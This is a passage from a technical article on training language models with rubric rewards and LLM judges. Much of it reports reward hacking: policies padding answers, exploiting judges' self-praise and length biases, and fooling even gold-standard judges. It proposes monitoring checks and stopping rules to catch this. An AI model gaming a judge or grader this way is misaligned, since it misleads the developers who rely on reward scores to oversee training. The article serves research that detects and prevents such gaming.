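| Original criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Protocol-level rubrics recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost in medicine and 7.5 of the 11.2 points lost in science, where the researchers measured appropriateness with four general criteria. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them was enough for most of the medical gain, but it recovered at most 3.2 points in science. There, the model that created the dimensions also had to rewrite the criteria.

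Three simpler remedies failed. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing credit for formatting and duplicates did not improve appropriateness. A KL penalty, the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, helped only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter and raised appropriateness by about one point. Those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show that length is harmless. But they were shorter than the protocol-level policy's answers, which scored almost ten points higher.

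*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the medical collapse only to how the reward combines the criteria, not to the criteria themselves, but its results suggest that omissions matter too. Adding one criterion that required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under the additive reward, almost as much as grouping did. This gain is partly expected, because the added criterion closely resembles what the consensus criteria test. Still, developers who know that a rubric omits something should add a criterion for it.

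In medicine, a single overall rating did as well as the protocol-level rubric, and Gunjal and colleagues also found this implicit aggregation successful. Giving partial credit for each dimension worked equally well (36.3). So requiring every criterion to hold is probably not essential, as long as the reward doesn't add up isolated verdicts.

Grouping also makes the judge's task harder, because the judge must give one verdict for all the criteria in a dimension. In Mahmoud and colleagues' classification, the most common kind of false credit was accepting a compound criterion when only part of it was met. It might be safer to have the judge give a separate verdict on each criterion and have a program check that all of them are positive.

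The size of the problem depends on the grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria was 0.62 (balanced F1), close to the average physician's 0.65. With GPT-5.6-luna as grader, appropriateness fell from 33.7 to 14.4 after training with the additive rubric. Protocol-level rubrics recovered 5.9 of the 19.3 points lost, a smaller share than with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as grader. Under both graders, the policy trained with protocol-level rubrics still scored well below the untrained model.

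### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Calling a panel of frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't require a judge. Like rubric-guided self-distillation, it relies on a policy giving better answers when its prompt contains the rubric. If training works, the policy should learn to give equally good answers without seeing the rubric.

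The self-internalization gap measures how far it has come. For each of N prompts x_i, the policy writes K answers o_ij with the rubric C_i in its prompt. The same policy then calculates how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\ell(o_{ij}\mid x_i)-\ell(o_{ij}\mid x_i,C_i)\Big]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The researchers used 300 prompts with ten answers each. The gap is normally negative because the answers are less probable without the rubric that guided them. It moves towards zero as the policy learns.

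Suppose the policy gives the tokens of these answers a geometric mean probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.30 without it. The gap is ln 0.30 − ln 0.50 = −0.51. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.40, the gap narrows to −0.22. If that probability later falls to 0.36, the gap widens to −0.33, and the developer should go back to the earlier checkpoint.

In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then level off tend to correlate highly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In all four, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. With the weak judge, the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run, long after the panel's reward had stopped improving. Across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel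 reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training reward's peak.

The gap could also narrow because the rubric-guided answers got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues ruled this out for the runs with the weak judge, where the panel's reward for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science.

However, the gap can't be used to detect what the rubric omits, because it measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, yet the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric. The gap is useful for deciding when to stop a run whose rubric has already passed other checks.

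### A monitoring routine

No single measure catches every false gain, so developers should combine several and keep all of them out of the reward.

| Check | How to run it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from another family | Grade held-out prompts with this judge and the training judge every 20 to 25 steps | Omissions in the rubric, and mistakes both judges make |
| Comparison without a rubric | Compare the current policy with the untrained one, in both orders, using judges from two families | Tricks that appeal to judges in general |
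| Task with checkable answers | Test accuracy in the same field at the same checkpoints | Bad advice, padding and unsound reasoning |
| Human samples | Read random answers and the highest-scoring ones | Rare failures, and errors the reader lacks the expertise to notice |

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, show how the first check works. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult prompts outside the training data. Claude cost about 20 times as much per token, so it was affordable for periodic tests but not for every rollout. The model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%.

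It is informative when one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, because a constant bias would shift all of a judge's scores by the same amount and couldn't make the two curves move in opposite directions. The size of the gap between the scores is uninformative, since one judge may simply be stricter. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors could also change as the policy changes, so the stronger judge is still not ground truth. In the Meta and Yale experiments, the policies learned to fool the gold-standard judge as well.

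LLM judges that compare answers without a rubric can contradict each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared the additive policies with the untrained models. In medicine, DeepSeek chose the untrained model in 65.7% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%. DeepSeek gave the trained policy credit for more complete answers despite their length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. When judges disagree this much, the developer has to decide what users need and ask people who know the field.

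General-purpose comparisons can also miss hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added biases to a judge to see when policies began to exploit them. One judge gave a bonus to answers that praised themselves. A policy trained with this bonus on instruction-following prompts scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without it. But in pairwise comparisons on Arena-Hard, a general-purpose benchmark, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5.

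Tests scored with answer keys don't depend on the judge's preferences, but they measure only part of what makes an answer good. For the 8-billion-parameter version of the additive policy, accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, barely changed, going from 69.0% to 68.9%, while appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In science, GPQA-Diamond accuracy even rose as appropriateness fell. A large drop on such a test is a good reason to stop training, but a stable score doesn't show that the answers are still good.

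If 5% of answers contain a new trick, a person who reads a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of seeing at least one of them, but the chance falls to 39% if only 1% of answers contain it. Reading the highest-scoring answers as well improves the odds, since successful tricks should be more common there. Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking, which could help select answers for people to read.

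The checks have to start early and continue to the end. In repeats of the additive runs from the protocol-level rubrics study, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. In Wang and colleagues' six runs with hacking, the estimated onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. Hacking began sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. Self-praise, which was less common in good answers, took longest to spread.

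### When to stop

Developers should save a checkpoint at each test and decide in advance what counts as a decline. One lower score may be noise, but they should stop the run if scores on an independent measure fall several times in a row, or if readers repeatedly find a new trick. They can then return to the checkpoint that did best on the independent measures. Bhattarai and colleagues instead chose their final checkpoint by the training judge's scores on held-out questions, which could favour a policy that had learned to exploit that judge.

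Stopping training early can be as useful as a more complex remedy. Yang and colleagues reduced hacking by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. With about half the criteria removed, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 30.1% in medicine and 57.4% in science late in training, as graded by Claude. Without this method, the late averages were 28.2% and 50.4%, but the scores had peaked at 31.2% and 67.5%. Stopping the ordinary runs at their peaks would therefore have produced policies that scored higher than the late averages from either method.

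Early stopping doesn't help if the rubric makes answers worse from the start. If answers already lose comparisons judged without the rubric after 50 steps, the developer should find out what is wrong with the answers, revise the criteria or how the reward combines them, and restart training from the original model. The final evaluation should use prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint, because picking the best of many scores makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is.

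## Why reasoning gets shorter or longer under these rewards

The reward affects how much a policy writes. Yu and colleagues tracked average response length during their audio training under three rewards. The table shows how length changed under each reward, along with the policy's final accuracy.

| Reward | Response length during training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | Level at first, then falls almost to zero | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
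| Outcome reward and evolving rubrics | Grows, becomes unstable and finally shoots up | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| The same with a length penalty | Stays within a narrow band | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

The first row shows length collapse, and Yu and colleagues describe the second as "unbounded" growth. That word can only refer to the trend, because the experiment capped responses at 1,024 tokens and covered one model and one dataset for 400 steps.

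Accuracy changed less than length. The policy trained on outcomes alone scored ten points higher on MMAU than the untrained model, even though its reasoning traces nearly disappeared. The policy whose traces kept getting longer scored only 0.6 to 1.2 points below the full method.

Yu and colleagues link the stable length to better accuracy, but their results on MMSU are little evidence that the written reasoning caused the improvement. The full method scored about ten points higher than the untrained model on perception questions, but only 0.6 points higher on reasoning questions.

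### How an outcome reward can remove the trace

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so the policy has no incentive to keep a reasoning trace. For the trace to shrink, however, short rollouts must also score at least slightly better than long ones.

Suppose a group has four short rollouts, three of them correct, and four long ones, two of them correct. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the short rollouts have an average advantage of +0.26 and the long ones −0.26. The update makes short responses more common, although the reward doesn't depend on length. Once hardly any rollouts contain reasoning, GRPO has almost none to compare with the short answers, so the policy may not start reasoning again even if it would help on harder questions.

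Short reasoning may suit audio questions. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and many questions depend mainly on recognising a sound. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, Ke-Omni-R, whose developers aimed for reasoning of about 50 words, scored 74.6% on MMAU, close to the policy trained on outcomes alone. Yu and colleagues also warn that unnecessary reasoning makes hallucination more likely. Longer reasoning also risks reaching the token limit before the model gives its answer, in which case the rollout earns no accuracy reward.

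The format reward did not prevent the collapse. It checks that a rollout has a marked section for reasoning, followed by an answer, and even one line of reasoning passes this check.

A model that answers without a reasoning trace may still work through the question internally, but a judge or human reader has no reasoning to check.

### Why DeepSeek's traces grew

In DeepSeek's R1-Zero model, described in January 2025, rule-checked rewards instead lengthened responses from hundreds of tokens to thousands as accuracy on competition mathematics rose.

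The questions probably explain part of the difference. An answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is almost never correct. Most of the problems also take several steps, and a model that writes down an intermediate result can use it in the next step. If none of four short rollouts is correct and two of four long ones are, the long rollouts have an average advantage of +0.58, and the update makes them more common. The reward is the same as in the audio example, but here it makes reasoning longer because reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer.

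The two experiments differ in other ways too. DeepSeek started from a far larger model, trained it for thousands of steps and allowed responses of more than 32,000 tokens. A policy limited to 1,024 tokens has little room to produce longer reasoning and be rewarded for it. To isolate the effect of question format, developers could train the same model twice on the same problems, once with answer options and once without.

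### Criteria that require more text

When the judge reads the trace, a rubric can reward the policy for citing a sound or ruling out an option, which it can't do in an empty trace. This probably explains why the audio traces did not collapse once Yu and colleagues added rubrics.

The same criteria also reward further writing. Suppose each additional sentence has an independent chance p of supplying the content that a criterion requires. A response of n sentences then meets the criterion with probability

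$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If p is 5%, the probability is 40% for ten sentences, 64% for twenty and 87% for forty. The gains get smaller, but more text can lower the score only if the rubric also contains criteria that extra text can violate.

GRPO can magnify these small gains. If seven rollouts score 0.80 and the longest scores 0.85, the longest gets an advantage of +2.6, the same as if it had scored 1.00. The policy's responses can therefore keep getting longer even when each addition raises the score very little.

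Every initial audio rubric had a criterion on focus and efficiency, which gave some protection against rambling. However, the variance filter can remove this criterion, as it did in the footsteps example, and may also do so when all eight rollouts become equally long-winded. The instructions for writing new criteria do not make up for this, because they list eight aspects of audio reasoning, including counting and emotion, but not brevity.

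Presence criteria dominate the rubrics used by Mahmoud and colleagues. In their medical run with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes no separate reasoning trace, but the same incentive to include more should apply to any trace that the judge scores. If the judge sees only the answer, the answer could grow while the trace shrinks.

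Mahmoud and colleagues examined how answer length relates to the rubric by following 500 prompts through eight checkpoints. They compared each prompt only with itself, because hard prompts tend to have both fewer criteria met and more errors, which would have made pooled results misleading. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53). Among the individual types of criteria, the correlation was highest for safety disclaimers (0.42). Absence criteria showed no correlation with length.

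These correlations don't prove that the presence criteria caused the growth. The share of presence criteria met and answer length both rose during training, so some correlation was almost certain.

### More claims and more errors

The longer medical answers contained more factual claims, including more false ones, even though the proportion of false claims was almost unrelated to the number of presence criteria met. If 20% of claims are false, an answer with 15 claims has three false ones, and an answer with 40 has eight. The true claims in an answer don't help a patient who acts on a false one.

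Answers that met more of the absence criteria forbidding a specific fault, such as inventing eligibility rules, tended to have fewer false claims (a correlation of −0.14) and a lower error rate (−0.13), though both correlations are weak.

The proportion of false claims can also rise with a weaker judge. This happened when Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the GRPO judge.

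How much answers lengthen also depends on the prompts. On HealthBench, answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B grew by a factor of 1.7, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, compared with a factor of 2.8 on prompts like those used in training. The HealthBench score rose with length before both roughly levelled off, so some of the added text evidently contained things physicians had asked for.

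### Judges that favour longer answers

A judge may reward length even when the rubric doesn't. Part of the reason may be a general preference for answers that look thorough, like the one Zheng and colleagues exposed with padded lists. False credits may also contribute, because if a judge accepts loose matches, a longer answer contains more passages that it could mistake for the required content.

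Comparing judges that use the same rubrics gives a better idea of this effect. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answers became 4.1 times as long with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 2.8 times as long with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the figures were 2.4 and 1.6. If the medical run with GPT-4o-mini also started at about 2,100 characters, its answers ended at about 8,500, or roughly 2,000 tokens, which was the maximum response length in training. The limit may therefore have stopped the growth.

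Liu and colleagues at Berkeley measured the length of answers to 1,000 HealthBench prompts after training with different judges on the same rubrics.

| Judge during training | Mean length in characters | Answers that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
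| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97.0% |

The test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or about 4,000 characters. Without that limit, the policies trained with the last two judges would have written considerably more. The figure for GPT-4o-mini is also uncertain, because Liu and colleagues give 3,869 characters in their table and 2,930 in their text. Still, every judge led to much longer answers, and the differences between judges are too large for the rubrics to be the only cause.

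Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge lengthened answers less than training with GPT-4o-mini in Scale AI's study, but more in Berkeley's. Of the differences between the two setups, the form of the verdict may matter most here, because Berkeley's single overall rating leaves more room for a general preference for length. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's preference for length in one experiment will hold in another.

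The effect of the extra text on the score also depended on the test. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B did worse than the untrained policy when Liu and colleagues cut answers short, but it ranked third of the five trained policies, at 0.322, when they allowed long ones. The policy trained with Gemini, which wrote the shortest answers of the trained policies in the table, ranked last when they allowed long answers. This may be partly because HealthBench, like the training reward, puts most of its weight on presence criteria. Since both create the same incentive, HealthBench scores can't show whether the extra length is useful.

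*EgoExo-Con* (2025), a study of whether models understand the same event in videos from different viewpoints, found that long reasoning traces earned high rewards from the judge but often came with lower accuracy. Developers should therefore check accuracy separately when a judge prefers longer traces.

### Dividing the loss by length

The training algorithm can affect length as well. In the original version of GRPO, the loss for each rollout is an average over its tokens. If rollout i has advantage A_i and contains |o_i| tokens, each token contributes to the update in proportion to

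$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, the update discourages each token of the short answer with a strength of 0.01 and each token of the long one with 0.001. Wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token when they are longer. Among correct answers, the update favors short ones because it reinforces each of their tokens more strongly.

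Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and argue that it, rather than better reasoning, may explain some of the growth in response length during training like DeepSeek's. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, no longer divides by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. In their experiments, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not fall.

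Other researchers also found that the averaging matters, though how much seems to depend on the starting model. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that averaging within each rollout failed to discourage repetition and gibberish in very long responses, so they gave every token in the batch equal weight. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a later comparison of such changes, found that equal token weights helped base models but did little for models that could already follow instructions.

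Dividing by length can't explain the three audio curves by itself, because Yu and colleagues report using GRPO throughout and changed only the reward. If their implementation divides by length, it could have strengthened both trends. It would favour short correct answers under the outcome reward. Under the rubric reward, some rollouts in almost every group score below the group mean however good they are, and the long ones would be penalised less per token. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues tested GRPO without the division, so we don't know how much it contributed to the growth in their experiments.

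### When a change in length is useful

Reasoning can get longer as a side effect of getting better. With Mang and colleagues' rubrics for mathematics, the policy's derivations became longer and more detailed. Some of the added detail supplied what was missing from solutions with miracle steps, which jump to the correct value without deriving it. Skipping the derivation makes a solution shorter, but that is no reason to prefer it. Not all of the added detail was correct, though, and errors that left the answer unchanged became more common.

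Rubric rewards don't always lengthen responses. In a training run described in *Autorubric*, responses became 33% shorter. This could happen if the criteria favour direct answers or if the model already wrote more than the criteria require before this training. One run can't establish which explanation is right, but it does show that whether responses get longer depends on the setup.

Developers should read what the policy has added or removed before deciding that a change in length is a fault. In a mathematical solution, they can check whether each new line supports a later one. In a medical answer, they can check whether each new claim is true and whether the patient needed it. If the additions are mostly repetition, disclaimers or unsupported claims, a length penalty may help, but it won't correct the criteria or the judge that rewarded them.

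## Controlling the length of reasoning

Developers can control length directly by adding a reward term that depends on the number of tokens. Such terms have stopped reasoning traces from growing or disappearing, but badly designed ones have led models to drop the reasoning or pad it.

### The price of a token

Yu and colleagues added this term to their audio reward:

$$R_{\text{length}} = 1 - \frac{n}{L}$$

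Here n is the number of tokens in the reasoning trace and L is a reference length, which they set to 256 tokens. The term has a weight δ of 0.15, and the rubric has a weight γ of 0.5. Suppose a rollout could meet one more criterion, with weight w, by adding m tokens. The criterion adds γw to the reward and the tokens subtract δm/L, so the extra text raises the reward only if

$$m < \frac{\gamma\, w\, L}{\delta}$$

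Meeting a criterion with a weight of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the reward, which offsets the length penalty for up to a third of L, or about 85 tokens. In the footsteps example, the criterion about telling a field from woods has a weight of 0.35 and offsets the penalty for 299 tokens. A correct answer adds 0.9, which offsets the penalty for 1,536 tokens. Responses could have at most 1,024 tokens, so a wrong answer could never outscore a correct one just by being shorter.

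Yu and colleagues list L as the "target reasoning length", which is misleading because nothing in the formula changes at 256 tokens. The constant 1 cancels out of the advantage, leaving a fixed penalty of about 0.0006 per token at every length. Doubling both δ and L would leave the training unchanged.

A fixed penalty per token can still produce a stable length, because each additional sentence tends to add less reward than the one before. Suppose again that every sentence has a 5% chance of meeting each criterion, and that a sentence has 20 tokens. The first sentence then adds 0.025 to the expected reward and incurs a penalty of 0.012. By the sixteenth sentence, the expected gain is smaller than the penalty, so the best length is 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens. Without the rubric, even the first sentence would lower the reward unless it made a correct answer more likely, so adding the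 same penalty to an outcome reward would probably speed up length collapse.

### What the audio penalty added

Yu and colleagues tried four penalty weights with the rubric weight fixed at 0.5. The table also includes their run without a penalty and the break-even point for a criterion weighted 0.1.

| Penalty weight δ | Tokens that the criterion pays for | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
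| 0 (no penalty) | No limit | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| 0.05 | 256 | 77.4% | 63.7% | 64.3% |
| 0.10 | 128 | 77.7% | 66.1% | 65.6% |
| 0.15 | 85 | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| 0.20 | 64 | 77.2% | 64.4% | 64.7% |

Yu and colleagues explain the sweep as a balance between a small penalty, which allows overlong traces, and a large one, which compresses them too much. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why a weight of 0.05 did worse than no penalty on both MMAR and MMSU. The drop is about as large as the 0.6 to 1.2 points that the chosen weight of 0.15 gained over no penalty, so much of the variation in the table may be noise. They chose both the penalty weight and the rubric weight using the benchmarks they report.

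The evidence that the penalty stopped the growth in length is much stronger. Shorter traces also save computation and leave the judge less to read, which could justify a penalty even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

### Three other shapes

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti et al., 2026) compares three other length terms. Gnani.AI ran these experiments while developing a model for English and eight Indian languages, but they did not contribute to the released version. For each prompt, the policy sampled 16 rollouts, and a judge compared their answers in pairs without seeing the reasoning. The formulas below are the simplest ones with each shape, where T is a chosen length.

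| Length term | Simple formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the shortest trace | A bonus for the rollout with the fewest tokens | Reasoning fell to zero |
| Two-sided ramp | −k × the distance between n and T | Reasoning became 60% shorter, and the AIME score fell by more than 25 points |
| One-sided penalty | −k × (n − T) above T, and 0 below it | Judged quality held up, so the team adopted it |

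A bonus for the shortest trace in a group favours shorter reasoning at any length. A 40-token trace beats a 50-token one, just as a 4,000-token trace beats longer ones. Because the judge did not see the reasoning, a longer trace could earn more reward only by improving the answer, and apparently that was not enough to offset the bonus. The audio penalty also favours the shorter of two traces at any length, but there the judge scored the trace itself, so writing one could still earn reward directly.

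The two-sided ramp pulls every trace towards the same length, regardless of how much reasoning the question requires. In a related training run by Raj and colleagues, half of the outputs had no more than about 2,200 tokens, but one in twenty had more than 11,700. A target near the middle of that range would shorten the longest traces most, and the model probably needs those for competition problems like the ones in the AIME. On easy questions, the ramp would reward the model for padding its traces up to the target.

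The one-sided penalty reduces reward only for very long traces, those above T, so it can't stop traces from disappearing for other reasons. A policy trained against the judge scored 2.7 points higher in mathematics and 13.2 points higher on a coding benchmark than the team's earlier experimental model. Most of that gain presumably came from the judge's reward, but the result suggests that the adopted penalty did not hurt mathematics performance as the ramp had.

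Any of these terms can become too strong when the other rewards in a group are equal, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose eight correct rollouts have the same rubric score and traces ranging from 100 to 170 tokens in steps of 10. Under the audio penalty, their rewards differ by at most 0.04, yet the shortest has an advantage of +1.53. In one run, Raj and colleagues prevented this by never dividing by less than 0.05, which would reduce the shortest rollout's advantage to about +0.41.

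### Rewarding length only for correct answers

When traces are too short, developers can reward length instead. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to apply Netflix's content guidelines. One task was to decide whether a user's query broke the rules on sensitive content. The outcome reward r was 1 or 0 and came from human labels rather than a judge.

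Before training, the model reached a macro-F1 of 0.805 on this task when it reasoned and 0.748 when it didn't. Plain GRPO shortened its responses and lowered the score to 0.749, so training removed the benefit of reasoning. The division by length in GRPO was not the main cause of the decline, because Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops it, reached only 0.758.

Dong and colleagues then tried three length rewards:

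| Reward during training | Mean length in tokens | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 300 | 0.805 |
| Outcome reward only | 170 | 0.749 |
| Outcome reward plus a bonus that grows with length | 8,192 | 0.210 |
| Outcome reward minus a penalty for falling short of a target | 990 | 0.760 |
| Outcome reward plus a length bonus for correct answers | 980 | 0.851 |

With an unlimited bonus, the policy repeated nonsense until it reached the maximum length. The second design replaced the bonus with a penalty for traces shorter than T:

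$$r_{\text{total}} = r + \lambda \min(0,\; n - T)$$

This brought the length close to the target, but the policy filled the space with coherent, useless text and then guessed. The successful design pays for length only when the answer is correct:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \begin{cases} r + \lambda n & \text{if } r = 1 \text{ and } n < T \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set T to 1,000 tokens and λ to 0.0002, so the bonus stays below 0.2 and a wrong answer can never score higher than a correct one. The conditional bonus raised the score from 0.519 with plain GRPO to 0.572 on a harder task, judging whether a title in the catalogue fits a query. Reasoning had not helped on that task before training.

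Each score is an average of five runs, and the standard deviation between runs was below 0.01, so the gains are much larger than the noise. The second and third designs produced traces of nearly the same length, so length alone can't explain the difference between 0.760 and 0.851.

Groups where every answer is wrong may be part of the explanation. In such a group, the penalty for short traces still makes the longest wrong answer more likely, while the conditional bonus leaves all the rewards at zero, so the model is not updated.

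However, the condition does not rule out padding. If every answer in a group is correct, the rollouts' rewards differ only by length, so useless text is rewarded as much as useful reasoning. The trained policy answered 90.6% of test items correctly. If each rollout independently had that chance of being correct, 45% of groups of eight would be entirely correct. Dong and colleagues leave to later work whether the traces faithfully explain the answers.

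Their formula also has a sudden drop that matters to developers who copy it. A correct rollout with 999 tokens scores almost 1.2, but one with 1,000 tokens scores 1.0. Dong and colleagues describe the bonus as capped at the target, but a capped bonus would add λ times the smaller of n and T. The drop discourages traces that pass the target, while a cap would only stop rewarding extra length.

Using this bonus with a rubric would require a reliable way to decide which answers count as correct. If the judge decides, a wrong answer that it accepts would earn the length bonus too, and long, wrong answers would gain most from the judge's mistakes.

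### Two remedies for long answers

Liu and colleagues at Berkeley tested two ways to limit the growth in answer length that followed training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One was an explicit length penalty. The other was low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

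where training changes only the narrow matrices B and A. The rank r, here 32, limits how complex the correction can be, and α, here 64, sets its scale. For a matrix with 2,500 rows and 2,500 columns, this means training 160,000 numbers instead of 6.25 million.

| Training | Mean length in characters | Answers that reached the limit | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,610 | 4.2% | 0.266 |
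| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 3,869 | 42.9% | 0.296 |
| The same with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% | 0.314 |
| The same with LoRA | 1,629 | 1.4% | 0.295 |

These figures come from the results table. The lengths in the running text are shorter, including 1,058 characters for LoRA, but they also show LoRA cutting the length by more than half with almost no change in score.

The penalty looks like the better remedy, though its gain of 0.018 may not reflect better advice. The test cut long answers short, which favours a policy that finishes within the limit. The gain is also small relative to the confidence intervals for similar scores, which extend about 0.02 either way, and GPT-4o-mini was both training judge and evaluator. The results do show that a policy can write answers less than half as long without losing score on this test.

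LoRA seems to have worked partly by limiting what the policy learned. Three policies trained with different judges scored between 0.296 and 0.330 with ordinary training, but all three scored 0.295 with LoRA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the small size of LoRA's correction, rather than the quality of the reward, limited the scores. They also observed that the reward rose more slowly with LoRA, so after 100 steps the policy may simply have been at an earlier stage of training. A developer who has paid for a better judge would lose most of the benefit by using LoRA in this way.

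### Diagnosing a length problem

Before training, developers should test the policy with and without reasoning, as Dong and colleagues did. If reasoning raises accuracy, the reasoning is worth protecting. If reasoning doesn't affect accuracy and nobody needs to read the traces, a collapse in its length may do little harm.

During training, researchers should plot the lengths of the reasoning trace and the final answer separately, since one can grow while the other shrinks. A few extremely long traces can be hard to see in the average, so it also helps to plot the 95th percentile and the share of rollouts that reach the token limit. Researchers should show accuracy on held-out questions and each term of the reward on the same page.

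| What the curves show | Likely problem | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length approaches zero under an outcome reward | Length collapse | Reward sound reasoning, or pay for length only when the answer is correct |
| Trace length approaches zero after adding a length term | The term rewards brevity at every length | Switch to a one-sided penalty |
| Length and rubric reward rise while accuracy stays flat | Criteria or a judge that favour extra text | Read the additions and revise the criteria, then add a penalty if growth continues |
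| Length settles at a chosen target without a gain in accuracy | Padding | Remove the target, or make the bonus depend on correctness |
| Traces get shorter and accuracy falls mainly on hard questions | Too strong a penalty | Raise the threshold or lower the price per token |
| Many rollouts reach the token limit | Missing answers may be lowering the scores | Repeat the test with a higher limit before changing the reward |

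The first few training steps can be misleading. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, length fell briefly before the long rise, and the collapse at Netflix became visible only after about 70 steps. Developers should wait for a sustained trend, then change one setting at a time and restart from a checkpoint saved before the problem began.

Developers can choose a linear penalty by working backwards from the break-even formula. Suppose the rubric weight is 0.5 and a typical criterion has a weight of 0.2. If 100 tokens should be enough to meet that criterion, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.001 per token, about 1.7 times the penalty in the audio experiment. Developers should then check that a correct answer of the maximum length still scores higher than a wrong answer with no reasoning.

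To check whether the length term lowered accuracy, developers should compare runs with and without it on the same questions, using a token limit that few answers reach. They should score hard questions separately, because an average over mostly easy ones could hide a loss like the 25 points on the AIME. Detecting small differences also requires many questions or repeated training runs. At 65% accuracy on 1,000 questions, sampling error alone is about three points either way for a single score. Comparing the runs question by question reduces that error, but a one-point gain could still be due to chance.

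To test whether the remaining reasoning affects the answer, the developer can cut the policy's traces off halfway, or replace them with traces from other questions, and have the policy answer from there. If accuracy barely changes, the length term has probably preserved text that the policy doesn't use.
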